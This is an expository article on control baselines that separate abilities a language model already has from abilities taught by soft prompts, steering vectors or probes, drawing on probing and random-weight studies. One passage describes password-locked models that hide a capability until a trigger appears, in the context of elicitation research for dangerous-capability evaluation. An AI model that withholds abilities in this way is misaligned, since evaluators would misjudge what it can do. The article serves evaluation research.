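# Control baselines for telling elicited ability from taught ability in white-box interventions on language models

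## What is the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching it?

A language model predicts what comes next in a text, using weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. Companies, government institutes and outside researchers test these models to find out what they can do, but a model may fail a task that its weights would let it do because the test didn't prompt it in the right way. Evaluators with access to the weights can also use the model's internals to search for a small change that raises its score. This change, called a white-box intervention, can be to the model's inputs, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) or a few of its parameters. When an intervention raises the score, the evaluator has to work out whether the ability came from the model or from the search. Control baselines help by repeating the search with one of these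 possible sources removed.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can spot a certain security flaw in short pieces of code. When asked in plain words, the model answers "yes" or "no" and is right half the time, no better than chance. The evaluator freezes the model's weights and puts a few adjustable vectors in front of every question. An algorithm tunes those vectors on 1,000 labelled examples. The model then scores 90% on 200 new examples.

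That 90% score could have come from any of four sources, or a mixture of them. Training may have left knowledge of the flaw in the model's weights, which the vectors only activated. The architecture may account for much of the score, since transformers are built to compare and copy pieces of their input, and some tasks need little more. The optimiser used all 1,000 labels, so it could have written their content into the vectors. The training and test items may also share regularities unrelated to security. If most of the flawed snippets came from one project with its own naming habits, a rule about names would do well on the test items too.

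### The parts of a transformer that an intervention touches

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step gives every position a weighted average of information from itself and the positions before it, and a feedforward step then works on each position separately. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, write layer i in one line:

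x⁽ⁱ⁾ = x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + ATTᵢ(x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾) + FNNᵢ(x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + ATTᵢ(x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾))

Each layer adds its results to what it received. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. It makes intervening easy because whatever an experimenter adds at one layer is available to every later layer. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the final position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An intervention succeeds when it shifts these probabilities towards the right answers.

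### Three interventions

A soft prompt is a short sequence of optimised vectors placed before or among the input embeddings of a frozen model. With m of them in front of a question x, the first layer receives

[p₁, …, pₘ, E(x₁), …, E(xₙ)]

where E looks up the embedding of a token. A written prompt occupies the same place but has to use vectors from the model's vocabulary, whereas p₁ to pₘ can take any values. To find good ones, the evaluator collects questions xₖ with correct answers yₖ and minimises

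L(P) = −Σₖ log p_θ(yₖ | P, xₖ)

over the prompt P alone, with the weights θ fixed. The loss L is large when the model gives the right answers a low probability. Gradient descent passes the error backwards through the frozen layers to work out which small change to each number in P would lower the loss, makes that change, and starts again.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, ran this search for 30,000 steps per task on T5, a family of Google models. A five-vector prompt for the largest model, which has 11 billion weights, contains 20,480 adjustable numbers. With the default prompt of 100 vectors, that model matched full fine-tuning (further training of all the weights) on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Starting the search from the embeddings of the task's class labels helped smaller models, and those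 labels were typically still the vocabulary items nearest to the finished vectors. Lester and colleagues could not otherwise interpret the prompts they found.

Inside the model, a soft prompt acts on the question through attention. A position whose attention output would have been o now has

o′ = (1 − a)o + Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, with a = Σⱼ aⱼ

where aⱼ is the share of attention that goes to prompt position j and vⱼ is the vector it contributes. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) uses this decomposition for prefix tuning, a close relative in which, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) sets out, the optimiser learns the prefix's attention vectors directly at every layer. There is a dispute about how much a prefix can do. Petrov and colleagues had argued in 2023 that it can only add a bias to the output of attention and cannot alter the attention pattern itself. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports experiments in which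 the pattern changed significantly, more so when the prefix was long relative to the input. The wider a method's grip on the computation, the more it could in principle teach, so this bears on how suspicious an evaluator should be of a tuned prefix.

A steering vector bypasses the input and goes straight into the residual stream. At a chosen layer the evaluator replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

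where v is a direction with as many entries as h, and α sets the strength. The same v goes in whatever the question is. A common recipe for v is to run the model on two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest, average the activations for each set, and subtract. Another is to optimise v on labelled examples, exactly as with a soft prompt. The recipes differ in where the content comes from: a difference of averages is made of the model's own activations, while an optimised vector can be anything that lowers the loss. It can even originate in another model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) treats capabilities as shifts in activations and uses a low-rank linear map to fit a direction from one model to the activations of another. It reports gains from moving step-by-step reasoning from a Qwen model with 14 billion weights to one with 7 billion, and in a case like that the larger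 model joins the list of possible sources.

A learned subspace replacement overwrites part of the activation. Let R be a matrix with r orthonormal rows, where r is much smaller than the width d of the residual stream, so that Rh gives the coordinates of h along r learned directions. The intervention is

h′ = h + Rᵀ(s − Rh)

The edit replaces the contents of those r coordinates with the vector s and leaves the rest of h unchanged. How s is chosen matters most. The evaluator can copy it from the model's activations on a different input, so the new content at least comes from the model. Or the optimiser can learn a rule such as s = Wh + b, which makes the edit a small trained function. Its output varies with the question, so it has more freedom than a constant vector. It also has more adjustable parameters. At d = 4,096, the width of the largest T5, a steering vector has 4,096, while a four-dimensional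 replacement with a learned W and b has about 33,000.

### Elicited ability and taught ability

An intervention elicits an ability when it only makes accessible what the weights already encode. It teaches an ability when the intervention, or the data used to fit it, supplies task information that the ability depends on. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for fine-tuning, where eliciting surfaces structure that was present but not readily accessible and teaching encodes predictive structure that the model lacked. In a frozen model, the added structure must be in the intervention because the weights don't change. How strictly to interpret "already encode" is contested. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) considers what a model can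 practically produce within a finite budget.

Eliciting an ability also takes information, so a gain from labelled examples doesn't by itself mean the ability was taught. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct replies, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". One worked example can be enough to show which kind of reply the user wants. An example that identifies one of m equally likely rules removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, or about ten bits for a thousand rules, even if it doesn't state the rule.

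In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) studied a case simple enough that the best possible predictions can be calculated exactly. They trained a transformer to predict sequences of flips from coins with random biases, then tuned a prompt of six vectors for a coin with a bias of 0.2. With that prompt, the model predicted the coin's flips as well as the best possible predictor. This is a very clear case of elicitation, because training had already covered coins of every bias and the prompt only had to indicate which one was being flipped. Even so, an exhaustive search found no sequence of six ordinary tokens that matched the tuned vectors' performance.

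The same pretrained model could not reach the optimum on a different target, an even mixture of two coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Lengthening the prompt to 25 vectors did not help, but tuning all the weights did, so the prompt was limited by what the weights had already learned. A predictor trained on uniformly random biases narrows its belief to a single region as evidence comes in, and Genewein and colleagues argue that no prompt can easily make it hold two separate possibilities at once.

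In practice, gains will often be partly taught and partly elicited. Donoway and colleagues separate the format of an answer from its content, and an intervention could easily teach the format and elicit the content. In the code example, the vectors might teach the model that answers must be "yes" or "no", while the knowledge of the flaw comes from the model's training.

### Why a failed test cannot separate latent from absent

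A zero-shot score is what a model gets on the question alone, without worked examples or an intervention. It measures the model's output distribution under one wording. If that wording does not trigger a skill encoded in the weights, the model can score the same as one without the skill, as Donoway and colleagues note. Researchers can create this situation on purpose by training a password-locked model, which shows an ability only when a password is present. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compares elicitation techniques on models with deliberately hidden capabilities and observes that people have also drawn latent capabilities out of other models, sometimes long after release.

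Sometimes a model fails a test because its answer has the wrong form. Lester and colleagues found that several mid-sized T5 models scored 0% on many tasks even with a tuned prompt, because they never produced a legal class label and instead copied parts of the question or returned nothing. These models had learned only to fill marked gaps in text, and the problem became less severe after further training on ordinary text continuation. A score of 0% on a two-way choice is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the test measured something other than the skill.

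Single attempts also hide rare successes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites findings that models without post-training (the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour) can match or beat their post-trained versions when each gets enough tries per problem. A model that scores 1% on single attempts has a 63% chance of giving at least one right answer in 100 samples. But repeated sampling doesn't solve the evaluator's problem, because pure guessing on a yes-or-no question also soon produces the right answer.

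### Why frozen weights do not settle the matter

It is tempting to argue that, since the weights never changed, the model must have had the ability all along. But a model computes on whatever it receives, and the intervention is part of what it receives. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove how far this can go. They take a network with a single attention layer and random weights that nobody has trained. Given n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of some function, they solve a set of linear equations for each example to get one prompt vector. The equations make the attention score between a new input x and prompt vector i match −‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ², where σ is a chosen width, and make that vector contribute the answer yᵢ. A further adjustment suppresses the attention that the new input pays to itself. Softmax exponentiates the scores and normalises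 them, so the network's output is approximately

f̂(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

This is a weighted average of the stored answers in which the nearest examples count most, a standard statistical estimator from 1964. With enough examples, it approximates any function that meets a mild smoothness condition. Everything specific to the function is in the prompt, yet the network gets new inputs roughly right because neighbouring inputs have similar answers. An evaluator who knew only that the weights were frozen and that the network scored well on new inputs could wrongly conclude that it had a latent ability to compute the function.

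The theorem concerns smooth numerical functions and prompts built by formula, so it establishes a possibility but gives little evidence about what gradient descent finds in a large trained model. Experiments on small tasks point the same way. Genewein and colleagues tuned soft prompts for an untrained transformer and got nearly optimal predictions of coin flips, but the same tuning had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older type of network. Part of the gain therefore comes from the architecture. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze random middle layers, trained only the input and output embeddings, and reached 100% on four tasks, including ten-digit addition. They conclude that some algorithmic capabilities exist in transformers before any training. They may be right, but if any random transformer offers an ability, an evaluator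 can't use it to infer what a particular model learned.

Soft prompts can also make a transformer memorise a finite dataset, according to proofs cited by Yu and colleagues, who show that written prompts of limited length cannot do this for every assignment of answers. The 1,000 yes-or-no labels in the code example amount to at most 1,000 bits, while a five-vector prompt for the largest T5 can nominally hold about 655,000 bits at 32 bits per number. Donoway and colleagues caution that trained parameters rarely come near that limit. However, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a frozen transformer for which no prompt of any length fits a certain pair of training examples. Whether a soft prompt can teach therefore depends on the model and the task, and has to be tested case by case. Researchers had earlier met a similar problem with probes, small classifiers that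 predict a property from activations, and addressed it with control tasks.

### What the difference means for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, need to respond differently to latent and taught abilities. Donoway and colleagues reason that people with few resources may be able to unlock a latent capability with little data and computing power, while teaching a new one presents a higher and more predictable barrier. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In *Bits That Count* (2026), a single example was sometimes enough to unlock much of a model's maximum performance, whereas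 teaching to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. An evaluator who mistakes a taught ability for a latent one will raise an alarm over something an attacker would have to supply. The opposite mistake seems worse, since the evaluator clears a model for release when anyone with a handful of examples could elicit the ability. A taught ability can still be a risk if the necessary data are public and the method is routine, because the barrier is then low.

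## How did probing research separate the representation from the probe?

Computational linguists faced the same question several years earlier with probes. A typical probe takes the vector that a frozen model computes for one word in a sentence and outputs the word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. When a probe scored 97%, the model might have learned some grammar, or the probe might have learned the tags from its own training data, which often contained tens of thousands of correctly tagged sentences.

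Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed an untrained LSTM with random weights. When the probe had all the tagged sentences to learn from, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on part-of-speech tagging. When they cut the probe's data to 1%, the untrained network fell below every trained model, and even below a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. They suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of words and their tags. So they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, which worked better on the untrained network than on any trained one. A random network can preserve much of the information in a sentence, and a probe with enough examples can learn the tagging task itself.

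### A random tag for every word

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one doesn't measure what the probe can memorise from the trained network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to do that. Their control task has the same inputs and the same possible outputs as the real task, but arbitrary labels:

1. List every word type, meaning every distinct word, in the sentences.
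2. Draw one tag at random for each type, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
3. Relabel every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the relabelled sentences, and test it on relabelled sentences that it was not trained on.

Suppose the draw assigns "preposition" to *run* and "verb" to *noon*. The labels then look like this:

| Word in its sentence | Real tag | Control tag |
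|---|---|---|
| *run* in "They run at noon" | verb | preposition |
| *run* in "She went for a run" | noun | preposition |
| *noon* in "They run at noon" | noun | verb |
| *noon* in "We eat before noon" | noun | verb |

Knowing English grammar doesn't help predict the control tags in the last column. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and recall its tag from training, so it can only guess at words that weren't in the training sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If the real probe tags 97 of 100 words correctly and the control probe tags 71 correctly, selectivity is 26 points.

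Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTM layers. They compared linear probes, which score each tag with a weighted sum of the vector's entries, with probes that first pass the vector through one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They then restricted each probe to ten dimensions.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
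|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, ten dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, ten units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, ten units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The six probes were practically equal in accuracy on the real task. The larger ones scored only a tenth of a point higher than the plain linear probe, but they could memorise far more. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity, but smaller hidden layers, less training data and penalties on large weights all could.

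A harder task was to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three targets (the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last word) and kept that assignment across sentences. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the grammatical task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

Hewitt and Liang also applied the control task to a random baseline, an untrained LSTM running on ELMo's trained word embeddings. A probe with one hidden layer tagged 97.1% of words correctly on this baseline and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone showed no benefit from ELMo's training. But selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo. With linear probes, it was 20.6 and 31.4. They explain that word identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so a probe that does equally well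 there must be relying on something else. This inference is reasonable but indirect, and selectivity doesn't split a score into a part from the model and a part from the probe.

### Is memorising words a fair test?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that a control task of this kind is trivial. In real English, *love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible solution is therefore a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common tag covers 15% of cases, the table is right about 96% of the time (1 − 0.05 × 0.85). They also asked why a good probe should be bad at memorising, when learning words is a large part of knowing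 a language.

Their deeper objection is to the distinction between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes it. This distinction makes no difference under their definition of the aim of probing, which is to estimate the mutual information I(T; R), the number of bits by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the tag T. A probe's average loss gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should always use the best probe they can train.

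In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions, which leave the labels alone and remove information from the representation. Their function c replaces the vector for a word in context with a fixed vector for that word, so the context is lost. The gain from context is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

where H(T | ·) is the uncertainty about the tag that remains. The researcher estimates each term by training a separate probe. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. Fixed word vectors from a tool called fastText left 0.39 bits, and the vectors of BERT, a widely used Google model, left 0.23. The gain was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages on parts of speech. On the labels of grammatical relations it won in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

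Some of the estimated gains were negative, such as −0.13 bits for Turkish parts of speech. A true gain can't be negative, because applying a function to R cannot add information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to probes that had too little data to approximate the ideal ones. What the probe manages to learn, which their theory had set aside, therefore still affects the estimates as a source of error. They acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of how easily information can be extracted.

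They also acknowledge an awkward consequence of their theory. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about English and none about BERT. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) concludes that mutual information is the wrong target. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, but someone without the key can use only the readable version. Hewitt and colleagues instead measure what a limited family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. This is closer to what an evaluator needs to know, since elicitation also concerns what limited effort can make accessible.

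Hewitt and colleagues also changed how to subtract the baseline. They trained one probe on the fixed word vector B joined to the contextual vector R, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros, then took the difference in performance. This difference measures only the information that R adds to B. On coarse parts of speech, ordinary subtraction gave ELMo's first layer 0.20 bits and its second layer 0.16. The new method gave them 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the first layer's apparent lead came from information about word identity.

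Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction with a short derivation. They write a probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions q are from the true probabilities p. A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, which are the two explanations that Hewitt and Liang had wanted to separate. Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent, because their errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the representation. Their evidence for this in practice is thin. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. They call this high agreement because accuracy-based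 and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlated about as weakly. The derivation also assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. In a control task with one fixed tag per word they are not, because the word determines the tag and the representation usually reveals the word.

### The control score depends on the model too

An experiment in *Probing via Prompting* exposed the same weakness. The researchers posed probing as a question to GPT-2 and tuned a prefix until the model output the right tag. They compared this prefix with a linear probe and a probe with hidden layers, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with all its weights randomly reset.

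| Method | Real tags, trained model (%) | Control tags, trained model (%) | Real tags, random model (%) | Control tags, random model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. The prefix's control score was 67 points lower on the random model, where it barely beat the 6.58% that comes from always giving the most common tag. Even the linear probe's was 13 points lower. If only the probe could learn a control task, as Hewitt and Liang had assumed, the scores should have been about the same on both models. Their own results also suggest that the representation matters. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives their linear probe a control score of 75.7% on the untrained LSTM,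 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Their untrained network made memorising easier, while the random GPT-2 made it harder. One difference is that their LSTM kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, whereas the random GPT-2 had no trained parts.

The two controls point to opposite conclusions about the prefix. Its selectivity on the trained model was 19.8, the lowest of the three methods, which suggests that it learns a great deal from its training data. Its failure on the random model suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself. *Probing via Prompting* relies on the random-model result to conclude that prefixes are good probes. But a control score of 74% means that a prefix and a trained GPT-2 together learned an arbitrary table of words and tags, which pretraining could not have put in the weights. The table's contents came from the prefix, which relied on the trained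 model to use them. An intervention that fails completely on a random model can therefore still teach a trained one. The paper also warns that the prefix may learn the target task, and suggests that noise in a random model may obstruct the tuning.

### Controls in current use

Researchers still use both ideas but have had to adapt them. Belinkov's review of the field, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), says that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Words recur, so a probe can memorise the random tag assigned to each word and reuse it. In the security flaw example, every code snippet is different, so an evaluator would have to attach the random labels to some other feature that recurs.

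In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used position in the text as that feature. They had two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason step by step on 25 tasks and saved the hidden state at each generated token. They then copied each state into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled a state "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise, and trained a linear probe to predict the label. On questions left out of the probe's training data, the average AUROC was 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, and guessing gives 0.5.

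Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only how far along the chain a state is. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two kinds of control probe. For the per-position control, they gave all states at a given position, say the 40th token, the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. For the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. If 30% of the states at token 40 recovered the answer, 30% still carry that label, but the label no longer depends on which question a state came from. A probe can then do no better than predict the success rate at each position.

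The per-position control probes averaged 0.615 for LLaMA and 0.599 for Qwen, giving selectivities of 0.221 and 0.197. The within-position control probes averaged 0.552 and 0.532, giving selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263. Within-position selectivity was positive for every task on both models, though Qwen's was only 0.042 on the causal judgement task. These results make position an unlikely explanation for most of the probe's success, but they don't rule out other explanations, such as question difficulty. Shuffling among questions also breaks any link between the label and the question's difficulty, so a probe that only detected easy questions would pass this control too.

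Many studies use a simpler control and shuffle the labels of individual examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), accuracy on a three-way task was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332, almost exactly chance, with shuffled ones. Shuffling helps check for leaks between training and test data, but it leaves no rule to learn, so even a huge probe should score at chance on new examples. The result therefore doesn't measure how much the probe could have learned from consistent labels, as a control task is meant to do.

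Neither kind of random label shows whether the real labels follow some superficial feature of the text. Researchers can test for this by training a classifier on the text alone, without the model's representations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a classifier that uses only short strings of characters from the input. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions in training, requires both a randomised-label task and the strongest classifier possible using only surface differences between the two sets of questions. In the security example, a classifier that uses only the variable names would show how well naming habits alone predict the labels.

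Selectivity can also mislead when the data don't suit the control. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, omits control tasks because no word occurs in both its training and test sets, so memorising words can't help the probe. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used control tasks even where training and test phrases didn't overlap. The control probes scored below zero on a measure of fit there, so subtracting their scores made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. The paper also reports two grammatical tasks that depend heavily on context, where selectivity rose steadily during the model's training but stayed negative throughout. The probes could read arbitrary labels tied to single words more easily than the real labels, so negative selectivity on these tasks is poor evidence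 that the model had learned nothing.

### From reading states to changing them

A probe does not change the model. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. An intervention such as a soft prompt or a steering vector, by contrast, acts through the model's remaining layers and affects the model's own answers. A higher score therefore shows that the model can use whatever the intervention supplied. But it is harder to tell where the information came from, because the model now computes with the added content, as GPT-2 did with the arbitrary tags.

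A change in behaviour also doesn't show that the intervention did what its designer intended. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction that a probe had found in small models trained to track the nesting depth of brackets. A transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy, but a new probe fitted to the altered activations still read the depth perfectly. The deletion had not removed the information, although the drop in accuracy would normally count as evidence that the model needed what was deleted. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly until linear probes fell to chance, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting random subspaces of the same size. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, against less than 3% for the random deletions.

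Mehrafarin and Konstas also changed the model's states. For each question, they averaged its recovering states, subtracted half the average of its failed ones, and rotated the model's last hidden state toward the result before it answered. Accuracy without step-by-step reasoning rose from 46% to 85% on LLaMA and from 52% to 86% on Qwen. They conclude that the model's representation space contains a direction that leads to the answer. On arithmetic problems the model wrote out short intermediate steps, which supports this conclusion. However, they had sorted the states by whether the model answered correctly, and on a yes-or-no question that sorting alone can supply the answer. When they averaged the directions over a whole task, the benefit disappeared. This would happen if each direction contained the answer to its own question, but also if each question needs its own route to the answer.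 The probe's selectivity doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the rotation didn't use the probe's control labels. A control for the rotation would also need arbitrary targets, for instance by building directions from states that produce a chosen wrong answer and measuring how readily the model gives it.

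## What can a network with random weights do when only its inputs are optimised?

An untrained network has learned nothing, so anything an optimised input gets it to do must come from the architecture or the optimisation. In a random-weight control, the evaluator optimises the same intervention on an untrained model with the same architecture and compares its score with the trained model's. If the untrained model does nearly as well, the trained model's score is poor evidence that training gave it the ability. A low score on the untrained model is harder to interpret, because a good input may not exist or the search may have missed it.

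### Trained embeddings around frozen layers

Zhong and Andreas found that small GPT-2-style transformers could add ten-digit numbers with their layers frozen at random values. They trained only the token embeddings, the position embeddings (vectors that mark a token's position) and the unembedding (the final linear map from vectors to token scores). In their two-layer models of width 1,024, the frozen part had about 25.2 million parameters and the trained part had 90,000 to 627,000, depending on the task.

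Four of their seven tasks can be solved with a simple algorithm. In modular addition, the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 199. It trains on 95% of all possible pairs and is tested on the other 5%. In needle-in-a-haystack, it reads up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and must return the value of one of them. Decimal addition uses ten-digit numbers with the digits reversed, and parenthesis balancing uses strings of up to 60 brackets. The scores are medians over ten random starts.

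| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 (%) | Random layers, width 16 (%) | Fully trained, width 1,024 (%) | Fully trained, width 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 100.0 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0 | 26.6 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 100.0 |

The wide random networks solved every task, while a fully trained LSTM of the same width reached only 53% on ten-digit addition. At width 16, the random networks failed on three of the tasks. The contrast with full training is clearest for modular addition. The fully trained model also failed on needle-in-a-haystack, so the failure there is at least partly due to the small size. The 87.3% on parentheses is less impressive than it looks, because a transformer with its attention replaced by a plain running sum reached 97.3%. Zhong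 and Andreas attribute the wide, fully trained model's 92.3% to imperfect training settings.

They then trained only some of the outer parts at width 1,024.

| Trained parts | Modular addition, training pairs (%) | Modular addition, new pairs (%) | Needle-in-a-haystack (%) | Ten-digit addition (%) | Parenthesis balancing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding only | 47.9 | 0.4 | 17.7 | 27.3 | 92.3 |
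| Token and position embeddings | 68.3 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Token embeddings and unembedding | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 48.5 | 100.0 |

With the unembedding frozen, the model memorised two thirds of the modular sums it trained on but scored only 1.2% on new ones, where guessing would give 0.5%. It learned the general rule only when the optimiser could also train the unembedding.

A soft prompt leaves the question's token embeddings and the unembedding unchanged. Training the token embeddings gives every number or bracket in the question a new vector, and in modular addition these vectors formed circles, as they do in fully trained models. The two methods can still train a similar number of parameters. For ten-digit addition, Zhong and Andreas trained 104,448, and a 100-vector prompt at the same width has 102,400. Even so, their perfect scores are a poor estimate of what a soft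 prompt could do with the same random layers. Genewein and colleagues expect soft prompts to do only slightly worse than trained embeddings and unembeddings, if their results with coin flips carry over to such tasks. That is a large assumption, because with a coin the prompt only has to shift the odds between two outcomes.

### Memorising, storytelling and small subspaces

The fifth task had no rule to learn. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random value between 1 and 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of integers, so each answer held 9 bits, and trained models of width 128 to memorise them. The fully trained transformer got 80.5% right, or 2.88 bits per trainable parameter, while the one with random layers got 4.5%, or 0.41 bits per trainable parameter. Memorising through the inputs was less efficient, but it still stored about 107,000 bits.

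Zhong and Andreas reason that in the algorithmic tasks, the frozen layers must already compute the right function, up to a choice of how to encode inputs and outputs. Whether that counts as having the ability depends on the definition of ability. In the memorisation task, by contrast, they say the embeddings have to specify the whole function. So optimising the inputs of a random network can either find a computation in the frozen layers or store a lookup table in the embeddings, and an evaluator can't tell which from the procedure alone.

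Language modelling needs both. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a random transformer of width 512 with about 10 million trainable numbers reached a loss of 2.64, roughly equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. The best fully trained models reached 1.35, equivalent to about four tokens. A fully trained model of width 32, with 0.7 million weights, matched the random one, and adding more random layers didn't help. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical and kept to the same character, but they made little sense.

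Zhong and Andreas explain these results by what they call subspace selection, in which the trained embeddings steer the activations into a few directions where the random layers happen to compute something useful. In modular addition with random layers, the ten most important directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the activations after the embedding and 45% after the second layer, compared with about 1% if the variation were spread evenly over all 1,024 dimensions. The ten most variable single neurons accounted for only about 3%, so the useful subspace was spread across many neurons. A hand-built solution to modular addition needs at most six dimensions, far fewer than the network's 1,024.

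Memorisation and language modelling need more dimensions, and on these tasks the random networks concentrated their activations in fewer directions than the fully trained ones. The seventh task tested the subspace-selection explanation directly. Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings of random transformers to imitate the predictions of other small random transformers. The error rose sharply as the width of the target transformer increased from 12 to 16 to 32. If the explanation is correct, an untrained copy of a large language model, several thousand dimensions wide, should contain more useful subspaces than these small networks. But Zhong and Andreas warn that the trends may change as models grow.

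### A prompt that contains the function

Hsu and Lai's theorem concerns soft prompts proper, with the embedding and the output map fixed. It covers functions f that satisfy

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖^α, with 0 < α ≤ 1

which mathematicians call Hölder functions. The condition limits how fast f can change between nearby points. The inputs must lie on a compact manifold, a bounded smooth shape such as the surface of a sphere. The network has one attention layer of width d and no feedforward step. It receives an input x of k numbers as the vector (x, 1, 0, …, 0), and its output is a single number.

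Each prompt vector pᵢ stores one known example (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the network's output is the weighted average of stored answers described earlier. Let W be the scaled product of the attention layer's query and key matrices, so that the input's attention score for pᵢ is (x, 1, 0, …, 0)Wpᵢ. The score that would give the right weighting is

−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ² = −‖x‖²/2σ² + x·xᵢ/σ² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2σ²

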